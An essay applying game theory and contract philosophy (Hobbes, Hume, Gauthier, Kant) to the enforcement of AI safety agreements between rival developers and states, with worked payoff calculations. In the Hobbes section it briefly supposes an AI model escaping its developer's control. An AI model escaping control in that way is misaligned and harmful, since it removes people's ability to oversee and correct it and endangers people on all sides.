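# Enforcing commitments across borders and generations without a common authority, and what this means for AI safety obligations

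## What is a commitment without an enforcer, and why is it hard to keep?

A commitment without an enforcer is a promise between parties who have no common authority that can compel them all to comply, as a state can compel its citizens. Treaties between governments are the usual example. Others include AI safety agreements between companies in different countries and promises that depend on people not yet born. Philosophers, game theorists and international lawyers have all studied why anyone would keep such a promise when they would gain more by breaking it.

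Suppose two companies, one American and one Chinese, are each about to train a new AI model. Engineers at both think the training run is risky, because the model may be able to do much of the work of designing its own successor and nobody has a good way to check it. The two chief executives promise each other to delay their runs for six months so that safety research can catch up. Each then considers what the other might do. If the other company keeps its word, starting quietly now would bring a six-month lead. If the other company is already cheating, waiting means giving up the lead for nothing, since the dangerous model will exist anyway. An executive doesn't have to be reckless to reason this way, only to suspect that the other might be doing the same.

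*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, similarly describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

### What courts and police do, and where they stop

Suppose both companies were in the same country and had put the delay into a valid contract. Either could then sue if the other started training. A judge could demand records from the data centre, order the run to stop and award damages, and officials could seize assets if the company ignored the order. Most contracts never reach that point. The prospect of enforcement makes cheating less attractive from the start, so the parties can rely on each other without much trust.

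Governments are extending this kind of authority to AI at home. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. But an order from California would not apply outside American jurisdiction. It could stop the American company in the example while its Chinese rival continued, which also gives officials a reason to hesitate before issuing it. No authority above the two governments has comparable power. International courts generally hear cases only between states that have agreed to appear, and they have no police to enforce their rulings.

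Even companies under one government may have no one to enforce their promises to each other. Competition law can bar rivals from agreeing to hold back, and Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The government may also prefer a promise to a rule. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

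Commitments between generations are even harder to enforce. A cheated treaty partner can at least complain and retaliate, but people born in 2080 cannot sign anything today, and by the time they can object, those who broke a commitment to them may be dead. The people who make a promise now also have no way to hold a later generation to it. A milder form of this problem appears within a few years, whenever a new government or chief executive inherits a commitment that somebody else made.

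Without a common authority, an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, given what the others will do. Each party must also make a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that the party will still want to carry out, or will have no choice but to carry out, when the time comes. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes doubted that promises alone could meet this standard.

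### Two games with different problems

Game theory makes the executives' worry precise. To defect is to break an agreement that others keep, or to refuse to cooperate at all. Here it means starting the training run. Each company either delays or trains, and has four possible payoffs. T, the temptation, is what a company gets if it trains while the other delays. R, the reward, is what each gets if both delay. P, the punishment, is what each gets if both train. S, the sucker's payoff, is what a company gets if it delays while the other trains. The units are arbitrary, and only the order and rough spacing of the payoffs matter.

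| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) | Stag hunt (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both delay | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| A trains, B delays | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |
| A delays, B trains | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Both train | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Company A does better by training whatever B does: it gets 5 instead of 3 if B delays, and 1 instead of 0 if B trains. B faces the same sums. Both therefore train and end up with 1 each, although joint delay would have given them 3 each. Their promises change none of these numbers. A court would change them. A certain fine of more than 2 for training pushes the 5 below 3 and the 1 below 0, and delay becomes the better choice in every case. (All this holds for a single encounter; if the two expect to deal with each other again, fear of retaliation can do some of the work of the fine.)

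The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Its payoffs are the numbers above with T and R swapped. A company now gets 3 if it trains while its rival delays and 5 if both delay, so joint delay is self-enforcing as long as each company is sure the other will delay. Unfortunately, joint training is also stable, because a company that expects its rival to train gets 1 by training and 0 by delaying.

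In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on the probability, q, that A assigns to B delaying. Delaying is worth 5q to A and training is worth 3q + (1 − q), so A should delay if q is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, delaying is worth 3q and training is worth 5q + (1 − q), so training is better at every value of q. Its advantage is 1 + q, which grows as A becomes more confident that B will delay. Reassuring A that B will delay therefore solves the stag hunt but makes cheating more attractive in the prisoner's dilemma.

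With more than two parties, some can also free ride, which means they benefit from the others' restraint without showing any themselves. If five developers slow down and the world becomes safer, a sixth that keeps racing is safer too.

### Which game describes AI development?

Inspections, shared evidence and steady contact between rivals might be enough to hold an agreement together if the race to build advanced AI is a stag hunt, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, someone must also penalize cheating. Observers disagree about which it is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* assumes it is a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that the two end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation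 would bring the most growth. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) rejects that model and calls the race a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is the most useful treatment because its model allows either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated path to AI that can replace human thinking in most work. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. A careful country facing an accelerating one arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, and a stag hunt when it is smaller.

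Suppose being first is worth 10 (A), being second is worth 2 (B), and accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points (x), from 50% to 75%. Its expected gain is a quarter of the gap between A and B, or 2. If the shared danger does each side 1 unit of harm, the country is better off cheating. If the harm is 3, it is worse off cheating on a careful rival. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because the danger is present whatever it does.

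*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the probability of disaster to draw a similar dividing line. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once that probability passes 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two are equal in size. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a country whose rival has stopped cannot lose. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on whose values are used. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to end death from ageing may value winning far more than the essay assumes.

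The parties may also have nothing to agree on. In a single round of the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players only 1 each, which game theorists call Deadlock. Over the whole race, each player earns 59 points if both always play safe. If both always play unsafe, each earns on average 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Both playing safe is therefore better for them only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

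The two sides need not be in the same position. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of unequal capability and assumes that racing has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both states pause if their leaders believe losing control would do very great harm. Both race if their leaders believe it would do little harm, especially when the states are nearly equal in capability. Between these extremes, the model has one region that works like a stag hunt and another in which the more capable state pauses out of caution while the less capable one races to overtake it.

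These authors agree about the structure of the problem more than their titles suggest. Nearly all of them weigh the gain from being first against the shared danger, but they disagree about how large each is, and nobody has measured either. Governments and companies also act on the danger their leaders believe in, and American and Chinese leaders may believe different things. It seems prudent to plan for the prisoner's dilemma because, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out, any change that solves it would also solve the stag hunt. Planning for it requires an agreement with penalties, which is harder to negotiate than one without.

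### The three tasks of enforcement

A substitute for a court has to detect breaches, respond with consequences that matter to the violator, and keep the obligation in force when the people in charge change.

Detection matters in both games. A stag hunter needs evidence that the partner is still at the post, and players in a prisoner's dilemma can't punish cheating they haven't noticed. Cheating is hard to detect in AI because a firm can train a model in private and hold it back for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each speed up or slow down at any moment, and shows that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until release. The longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds.

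The response to a breach has to outweigh the gain from it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that cheats on an honest partner gains 2. If inspectors catch every cheat, a penalty slightly above 2 is enough. If they catch half, it must exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 20. The penalty must also be large relative to the company. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues, and a fine that would ruin a small firm would have little effect on a company that large. Responding to a breach also hurts the party that responds. If the honest company starts its own risky run, it brings back the danger that the promise was meant to avoid. When a breach injures several parties, each may free ride by waiting for another to respond.

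Keeping a commitment in force is hardly a problem for a six-month delay, but a limit on the speed of AI development might have to last ten years, through several elections and changes of management. Later leaders will not have taken part in the agreement, and they may face a stronger temptation to break it than the people who signed it.

### What AI developers might promise

How hard these tasks are depends on what the parties have promised. A safety obligation is a duty on those who build or host advanced AI, and the main kinds range roughly from least to most burdensome for them.

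| Obligation | What it requires | What a party risks by keeping it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Telling the other parties or an agreed body when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | Embarrassment and some technical secrets |
| Ban on a narrow dangerous use | Giving up one specified application of AI | Whatever advantage that application brings |
| Testing before release | Putting each new model through agreed safety tests and holding it back if it fails | Time and sales on each model |
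| Limit on pace | Keeping capability gains slow enough for safety work to keep up, while development continues | Its place at the frontier, by degrees |
| Halt | Stopping development beyond a stated level until agreed conditions hold | Its place at the frontier, and perhaps any chance of regaining it |

The order is only approximate. A ban on drones that kill without human confirmation is narrow, yet a state could give up more by accepting it than by accepting any testing rule. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, presents that case as a prisoner's dilemma. Its general scheme is still a fair guide. It matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. A company loses little if it reports an accident while its rival hides one, but it may lose its business if it slows down while its rival does not.

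Governments have begun with the less demanding measures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China and proposes legislation that would add testing, audits and limits on pace. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but others want one. When the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, more than 50,000 people had endorsed it. The ban would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work is safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead.

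## Is it rational to keep an agreement that nobody can force you to keep?

Contractarians, philosophers who derive duties from what self-interested people would agree to, have argued since the seventeenth century about whether people have a reason to keep a promise when they would gain by breaking it and no court can enforce it. They disagree mainly about what a promise-breaker stands to lose.

### Hobbes and the Foole

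Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), describes life without any government. People attack each other for gain, safety and reputation, and nobody farms or builds because nobody can count on keeping the results. Promises are little help, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Whoever acts first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger, and so "does but betray himself to his enemy". Any reasonable suspicion voids such an agreement, and each party judges its own suspicions. But the suspicion must rest on something that arose after the agreement. A company that agreed to a pause with a rival it knew to be secretive could not later cite that secrecy to justify quitting.

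One chapter later, Hobbes defends promise-keeping against a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever that benefits him. The Foole's strongest example is a prize, such as a kingdom, that would put the winner beyond retaliation. Hobbes replies that nobody survives a state of war without allies. People who break a covenant show that they think this reasonable, and no alliance would knowingly accept them. They can join one only if its members misjudge them, and it is unwise to stake one's life on that. Usurpers sometimes succeed, but they could not reasonably have expected to, and others learn from their success to try the same against them.

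The two chapters are in tension. Hobbes limits his reply to cases where one side has already performed or where some power can compel performance, so he never says that it is safe to go first. But if the second party has good reason to perform, the first should be able to foresee that and go ahead. Most likely, Hobbes thought that cheating an ally is foolish but that angry or greedy people do it anyway. An executive who pauses AI development first therefore depends on the rival both having an interest in pausing and being sensible enough to act on it.

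The reply also assumes that others find out about the cheating. If they don't, they have no reason to refuse an alliance with the cheater. Hobbes argues that relying on other people's ignorance is risky, but some risks are worth taking if the gain is large and detection is unlikely.

Hobbes thought that rulers live permanently in this lawless condition. He compares kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another, and notes the forts, guns and spies along their borders. Yet he doesn't call for a sovereign above them. Kings who arm themselves "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", so their subjects escape the misery of individuals who live without a government. Farmers behind a guarded frontier can still bring in the harvest, but a person with no government lacks that protection, and even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining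 with others. This reasoning applies only to rivalries that don't harm the people behind the frontier, and an AI model that escaped its developer's control would threaten people on both sides.

### Hume's farmers and rowers

The Scottish philosopher David Hume posed the same problem without the violence in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He imagines two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working together on both days, but neither feels any kindness toward the other, and whoever helps first expects nothing in return. So each works alone, and both lose their harvests.

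Hume's solution needs no sovereign. People learn from experience that a neighbour who has received help will often return it to get more. They then invent a form of words, the promise, and anyone who uses it accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" for failing to perform. Promising gives a farmer a new motive to help, because if he stays at home he loses future bargains as well as his neighbour's goodwill. In Hume's view, interest is the first obligation to keep a promise, and moral feeling joins it later, partly through the influence of education and politicians.

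Earlier in the *Treatise*, Hume describes two men who row a boat together by convention, although neither has promised the other anything. Their problem is easier than the farmers'. Each rower wants to pull as long as the other does, as in the stag hunt, so the convention holds from one stroke to the next. The second farmer, with his harvest already in the barn, would gain by staying at home unless he expects to need help with later harvests. A farmer who is about to sell his land and leave has no such reason to help. Hume's account therefore depends on the parties continuing to deal with each other and on other people hearing how they behaved. Game theorists have since worked out how patient the parties must be for this kind of cooperation to last.

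### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In *Morals by agreement*, the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1986) addresses that harder case, in which the parties meet only once. He distinguishes two dispositions. Straightforward maximizers always do whatever benefits them most. Constrained maximizers keep fair, mutually beneficial agreements with people who seem likely to keep them too, and treat everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would. Constraint is an advantage because, as Darwall (2022) explains, people can often make a beneficial agreement only if they are the sort who would keep it.

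Whether this works depends on how well people can judge each other. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Suppose a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and the exploited cooperator gets 0, while each person gets u″ from mutual cooperation and u′ from mutual defection. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer cooperates and is exploited.

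Both kinds start from u′, the value of mutual defection. A constrained maximizer gains a further u″ − u′ on meeting and recognising another, and loses u′ to each successful exploiter. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u′ from each victim. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

Constrained: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

Straightforward: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The constrained maximizer does better when

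p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

The first term compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second is the loss from meeting exploiters, which rises as cooperators become rarer. With u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. If cooperators recognise each other 60% of the time, constraint is the better choice only if exploiters succeed less than 20% of the time. When they succeed 10% of the time, a constrained maximizer expects a payoff of about 0.42 and a straightforward maximizer 0.37. When they succeed 30% of the time, the figures are 0.38 and 0.43.

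In the prisoner's dilemma between the two AI companies, the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 1, 3/5, 1/5 and 0 on this scale, so u″ = 3/5 and u′ = 1/5. With only two companies, r is the probability one company assigns to the other being a genuine cooperator.

| Share or probability of cooperators (r) | p/q must exceed, if u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3 | p/q must exceed, for the two AI companies |
|---|---|---|
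| 9 in 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 6.5 |

So a company that gives its rival a one-in-ten chance of being honest must be far better at detecting honesty than one that puts the chance at one in two.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation, then finds a deeper fault in the argument for constraint. The argument works for one newcomer entering a population of people who simply follow rules, but it doesn't show that constraint is rational when everyone else is also choosing rationally. This seriously limits how well it applies to AI developers, who are all choosing at once and watching each other.

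### Why not just pretend?

An obvious objection to Gauthier is that the best policy is to look like a constrained maximizer and then defect. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord pressed a version of it, and *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) discusses both the objection and Gauthier's answer. Gauthier concedes that constraint would be irrational if anyone could fake it perfectly. The formula gives the same result. Cooperators would then trust impostors as often as they trusted each other, so p would equal q, and the condition would fail whatever the payoffs because its first term is always greater than 1. But he argues that real people are translucent, and q already counts the impostors who get through. Cooperators also have every reason to become better judges of sincerity, which raises p and lowers q, and he thinks it is irrational to neglect that skill.

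This answer is fair but incomplete. Impostors have just as much reason to practise their disguise, and we cannot tell from the theory whether they would succeed.

Another objection is that keeping an agreement can still be irrational at the moment of choice. Suppose a constrained maximizer has found an honest partner, the partner has performed, and there will be no further dealings. The maximizer would lose nothing by defecting now. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's position in two steps. It is rational to acquire the disposition because of the benefits it brings, and it is then rational to act on it. Derek Parfit rejected the second step. Becoming the kind of person who ignores threats, even when doing so would be fatal, might be beneficial because nobody would bother to threaten such a person, but ignoring a real gunman would still be irrational.

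Game theorists have been harsher. The economist Ken Binmore calls Gauthier's approach the fallacy of the transparent disposition, because it requires people to bind themselves in advance by willpower and to let others see that they have done so. Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports that authorities on game theory dispute whether the prisoner's dilemma is a suitable tool for moral theory, and tries to defend some of Gauthier's earlier insights against their criticism.

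The critics seem right about the single encounter. If a disposition prevents its owner from defecting, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If it doesn't, the owner is still tempted to defect. Even so, a party that can fix its own future conduct, and let others see that it has done so, can make agreements that other parties can't.

### Can rivals read a company or a state?

Gauthier had people in mind, whose dispositions others can judge from a blush, a hesitation or the word of a friend. A company has no facial expressions to read, and even if its chief executive is sincere, someone else may hold the job next month. The closest thing a company has to a disposition lies in its ownership, its pay schemes, the law it operates under and the views of its staff.

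Companies and governments are in some ways easier to inspect than a person's character. Companies publish policies, file accounts, build data centres that are hard to hide, and employ people who may object or resign if managers break a promise. Governments pass budgets and laws, which democracies debate in public. But none of this reveals what a company is training or how capable the result is, and those are the facts that matter most for AI.

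Two cooperators can work together only if each recognises the other, so the party that is harder to read also limits the chances of both. Suppose a Chinese developer correctly identifies an honest American one 90% of the time, but the American developer correctly identifies an honest Chinese one only 40% of the time. If these judgments are independent, p is 36%. If a developer is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the company payoffs in the table would then require q to be below about 14%. Neither figure comes from measurement, but it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about a secretive rival based only on its word.

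The requirement is weaker when cheating gains little. Suppose two developers agree to report accidents, and each would do only slightly better by hiding its own than under mutual openness, so that u″ is 0.9 while u′ stays at 1/3. At r = 1/2, p then needs to be only about 1.8 times q. Rough knowledge of a rival may therefore be enough to make it rational to keep an agreement on an incident hotline, though far too little for an agreement to limit the pace of development.

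### Kant's league of states

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant looked for an arrangement between Hobbes's armed kings and a world government. He agreed with Hobbes that states without common laws are in a condition of war even when they aren't fighting. He thought reason required states to leave this condition as individuals had, by submitting to enforceable laws, but that states refuse to do so. Kant also feared that a world government would become a despotism, whose laws would weaken as its territory grew until it collapsed into anarchy.

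Kant instead proposed a federation that states join freely and that has no power to coerce them. Unlike a peace treaty, which ends one war, the federation is meant to end all war by securing each member's freedom. Kant thought it could begin with one powerful republic and spread as others joined. He also relied on citizens' reluctance to consent to a war they would have to fight and pay for, and on trade, which gives states a selfish interest in peace. His preliminary rules forbid treaties that secretly reserve a ground for a future war, as well as methods of warfare, such as assassination, that would destroy the trust a later peace requires.

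Kant admitted that hostility could still break out at any time under his proposed league of states, so the league cannot replace the coercive power that Hobbes thought agreements needed. Kant's idea that a state's own constitution can make its promises more believable abroad is more useful here, and it may also apply to companies. A law that makes a developer publish its safety practices at home also makes that developer easier for foreigners to understand.

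### Those who can neither help nor harm

Hobbes's argument for peace starts from rough equality, in which everyone has something to fear from everyone else, and his answer to the Foole depends on people needing allies. In *Of Justice*, part of the second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume asks what would happen without that equality. He imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist them or make their resentment felt. He argues that humans should treat the creatures gently, out of compassion, but would not be bound by justice in dealing with them, and that the creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans allowed it.

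A mere belief in superiority can have the same effect. Hume observes that Europeans' belief that they were superior tempted them to treat "Indians" as such creatures and to abandon even the restraints of humanity. By contrast, Hume argues that when separate societies trade for mutual convenience, the boundaries of justice widen to include them. A country with no frontier AI developer may therefore still have leverage over countries that have one, if it makes a component they cannot easily replace. A country with neither a developer nor such a component has little to withhold if a stronger country breaks a promise to it.

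Gauthier accepts a similar boundary. He bases morality on mutual advantage, which leaves out animals and the unborn. Kant does not accept it, because he considers a duty to the weak as binding as any other, but his league of states has no force of its own to uphold that duty. The unborn are the extreme case, because they cannot withhold anything from a government that breaks its word to them.

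## When does the threat of retaliation hold an agreement together?

Hume's farmers help each other because each expects to need help again next year. Whether that is enough reason to help depends on how much they care about next year. Game theorists measure this with the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of benefit received next period. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one period from now and 0.81 if it arrives in two. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end before the next period.

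### The basic threshold

Suppose the two AI companies face the prisoner's dilemma again and again, with the same payoffs as before (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0), and neither knows when their dealings will end. Each follows a rule called grim trigger. It delays as long as the other has always delayed, but after a single breach it trains in every period from then on. A company that keeps the agreement gets R every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A company that cheats gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

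δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14, because a cheat gains 2 immediately but forfeits later cooperation worth 18. At δ = 0.3, keeping the agreement is worth 4.3 and cheating is worth 5.4, so cheating is the better choice.

The sucker's payoff, S, doesn't appear in the condition because a company that is certain its partner follows grim trigger never expects to receive it. Real companies can't be certain of this, and laboratory experiments show that S matters a good deal when players are unsure what their partners will do.

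### Late answers and missed breaches

Grim trigger assumes that the honest company sees the breach at once and responds in the next period. If the cheat can instead enjoy T for k periods before any response, the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With k = 4, the required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the continuous-time version of this condition for agreements between states. He points out that if states could detect and answer a breach instantly, they would gain nothing by reneging and there would be no enforcement problem.

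With these payoffs, the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the honest company responds before future payoffs have lost half their value. Suppose an executive is perfectly patient but sees an even chance in each six-month period that a new training method will make the agreement worthless. The executive gains by cheating if they expect to hide it for more than six months. If the honest company notices a breach only when the model is released, it may therefore respond too late. A larger temptation payoff leaves less time to respond. If T were 9 instead of 5, deterring cheating with a four-period delay would require a δ of about 0.93.

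A breach may also go unnoticed altogether. Suppose the honest company has a chance q of noticing in each period that the breach continues. Each period of cheating brings an extra T − R and, with probability q, costs the cheat R − P in every later period. Cheating doesn't pay if

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

At δ = 0.9, q needs to be only about 0.11.

| Discount factor per period (δ) | Longest delay that still deters | Lowest chance of detection per period that still deters |
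|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period | 100% |
| 0.7 | 1 period | about 43% |
| 0.8 | 3 periods | 25% |
| 0.9 | 6 periods | about 11% |
| 0.95 | 13 periods | about 5% |

If a period is a month, an 11% chance of detection each month gives roughly a three-in-four chance over a year. That is a modest requirement for monitoring, although a δ of 0.9 per month already assumes that the agreement keeps half its value for more than six months. Unpredictable detection deters better than the table might suggest. A cheat who faces an 11% monthly risk lasts nine months on average, but would go ahead if those nine months were guaranteed to be safe.

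All these conditions assume that the honest side can still retaliate when it discovers a breach, which it could not do if the breach had given its rival a permanent lead.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is one of many ways to sustain cooperation. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. James Friedman proved a simple version. If every player does better under some outcome than in the equilibrium of the single game, sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome by threatening to return to the equilibrium permanently. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Their punishments last only a set number of periods,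 and a player who refuses to carry one out is punished next, so the threats are believable at every stage.

The theorem allows too many outcomes to predict which one will occur. Training in every period remains an equilibrium however patient the two companies are, because neither gains by delaying alone. Many unfair arrangements can also be equilibria. For example, if company B delays in every period while company A delays only in every other one, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B would get only 1 under mutual cheating, so the threat of returning to it can keep B delaying if δ is above about 0.84, compared with 0.5 for an even-handed agreement. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes the economist Jean Tirole, who called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". The theorem shows that two AI powers could hold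 each other to a safety agreement without a court, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, or on whose terms.

### A known last round

Cooperation is harder to sustain if everybody knows when it will end. Suppose the two companies agree not to train in each of the next ten months. In the tenth month neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both train. Both can foresee this in the ninth month, so they gain nothing by holding back then and train in that month too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so the agreement fails from the first month.

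People rarely behave this way. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss an explanation from the economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, which is that a player may be unsure whether its opponent is purely self-interested. Say company A thinks there is a 5% chance that B will keep its word until A breaks it, and a 95% chance that B will cheat from the start. If B is a cheat, A loses 1 point by trying cooperation. If B is honest, A gains 2 points for every round before the last, and can still cheat in the last round. Leaving discounting aside, A should try cooperation if at least 11 rounds remain. So a small doubt can support a long agreement, although the agreement still weakens towards the end.

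Laboratory results fit this fairly well. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length with ones that ended at random but lasted equally long on average, and found more cooperation when the end was uncertain. Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed evidence on fixed-length games and found that cooperation always falls close to zero in the last round. One experiment on contributions to a shared fund found no overall advantage for a random ending, so the effect may depend on the game. Even so, parties to a safety agreement with a fixed expiry date seem more likely to cheat as that date approaches.

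### Tit-for-tat and misread moves

Grim trigger is also dangerous in practice, because one breach ends cooperation for ever. The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for a better rule by asking game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the result and ran a second tournament with a random ending. It drew 62 entries, many from hobbyists, and tit-for-tat won again.

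Tit-for-tat can never outscore the opponent it is playing. It won the tournaments on total points because it did well with other cooperative programs and lost little to the exploitative ones. But every program in these tournaments had an accurate record of its opponent's moves, and later work showed that strict tit-for-tat does badly without one.

Suppose both AI companies follow tit-for-tat and both are delaying. B then sees new power lines at A's data centre and wrongly concludes that A has started training, when A only wants to serve more customers. B trains in the next period. Because A has been delaying all along, B goes back to delaying in the period after that, just as A retaliates. The two then take turns punishing each other, and their average payoff is 2.5 instead of 3. Another misreading may lead both to delay again or both to train at once. Even if mistakes are rare, over a long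 enough run each company averages 2.25, the same as if both chose by tossing coins.

The remedy is to forgive some apparent breaches, but not too many. A rival that cheats once and then behaves gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next period if the victim retaliates. A very patient rival therefore stays honest only if it expects retaliation at least two times in three. Companies with these payoffs could forgive up to a third of apparent breaches without encouraging real ones.

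People seem to learn for themselves to be more forgiving when some defections are accidental. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, a computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of one in eight. Strategies that waited for a second offence or returned to cooperation after punishing accounted for about 74% of play, compared with 47% when the computer reversed no choices. Cooperation persisted despite the errors in that experiment, but in another, by Aoyagi and Fréchette, it declined as the signals about other players' choices became noisier.

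### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Forgiveness must have a limit, however, because a party that excused every ambiguous sign of cheating would deter nothing. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel, a group of firms that keep prices high by limiting production. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price means that somebody overproduced or that customers bought less. In the model, the firms settle on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then limit production again.

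No firm in the model ever cheats, and the firms can work this out, so they know that a low price means only that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because if they let low prices pass, firms could overproduce without risk and none would have a reason to hold back. In Green and Porter's example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

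An agreement to limit the pace of AI development could run into the same difficulty. If a rival's new model is much better than expected, the rival may have secretly exceeded the limit on computing power, or its engineers may have found a more efficient method that the agreement allows. An agreement enforced only by retaliation would sometimes have to retaliate against the permitted discovery, and a period of unrestrained development might follow. For a railway, retaliation meant a few weeks of low fares. In AI, a false alarm could do far more harm, which is a strong reason to spend money on evidence that can tell the two explanations apart. The model also assumes that an industry's costs and demand stay stable, so that firms know what price is normal. AI developers have no comparable baseline for a normal rate of progress.

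### The temptation to forgive

After a breach, both companies get 1 per period when they could get 3, so each would gain by agreeing to start again. But a company that expects this has less to fear from cheating. If the two resume cooperation after one period of punishment, the cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 a period later, which never deters a company that discounts the future at all. Two periods of punishment deter cheating only if δ is at least 0.62. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) shows that in many games the possibility of starting again strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain.

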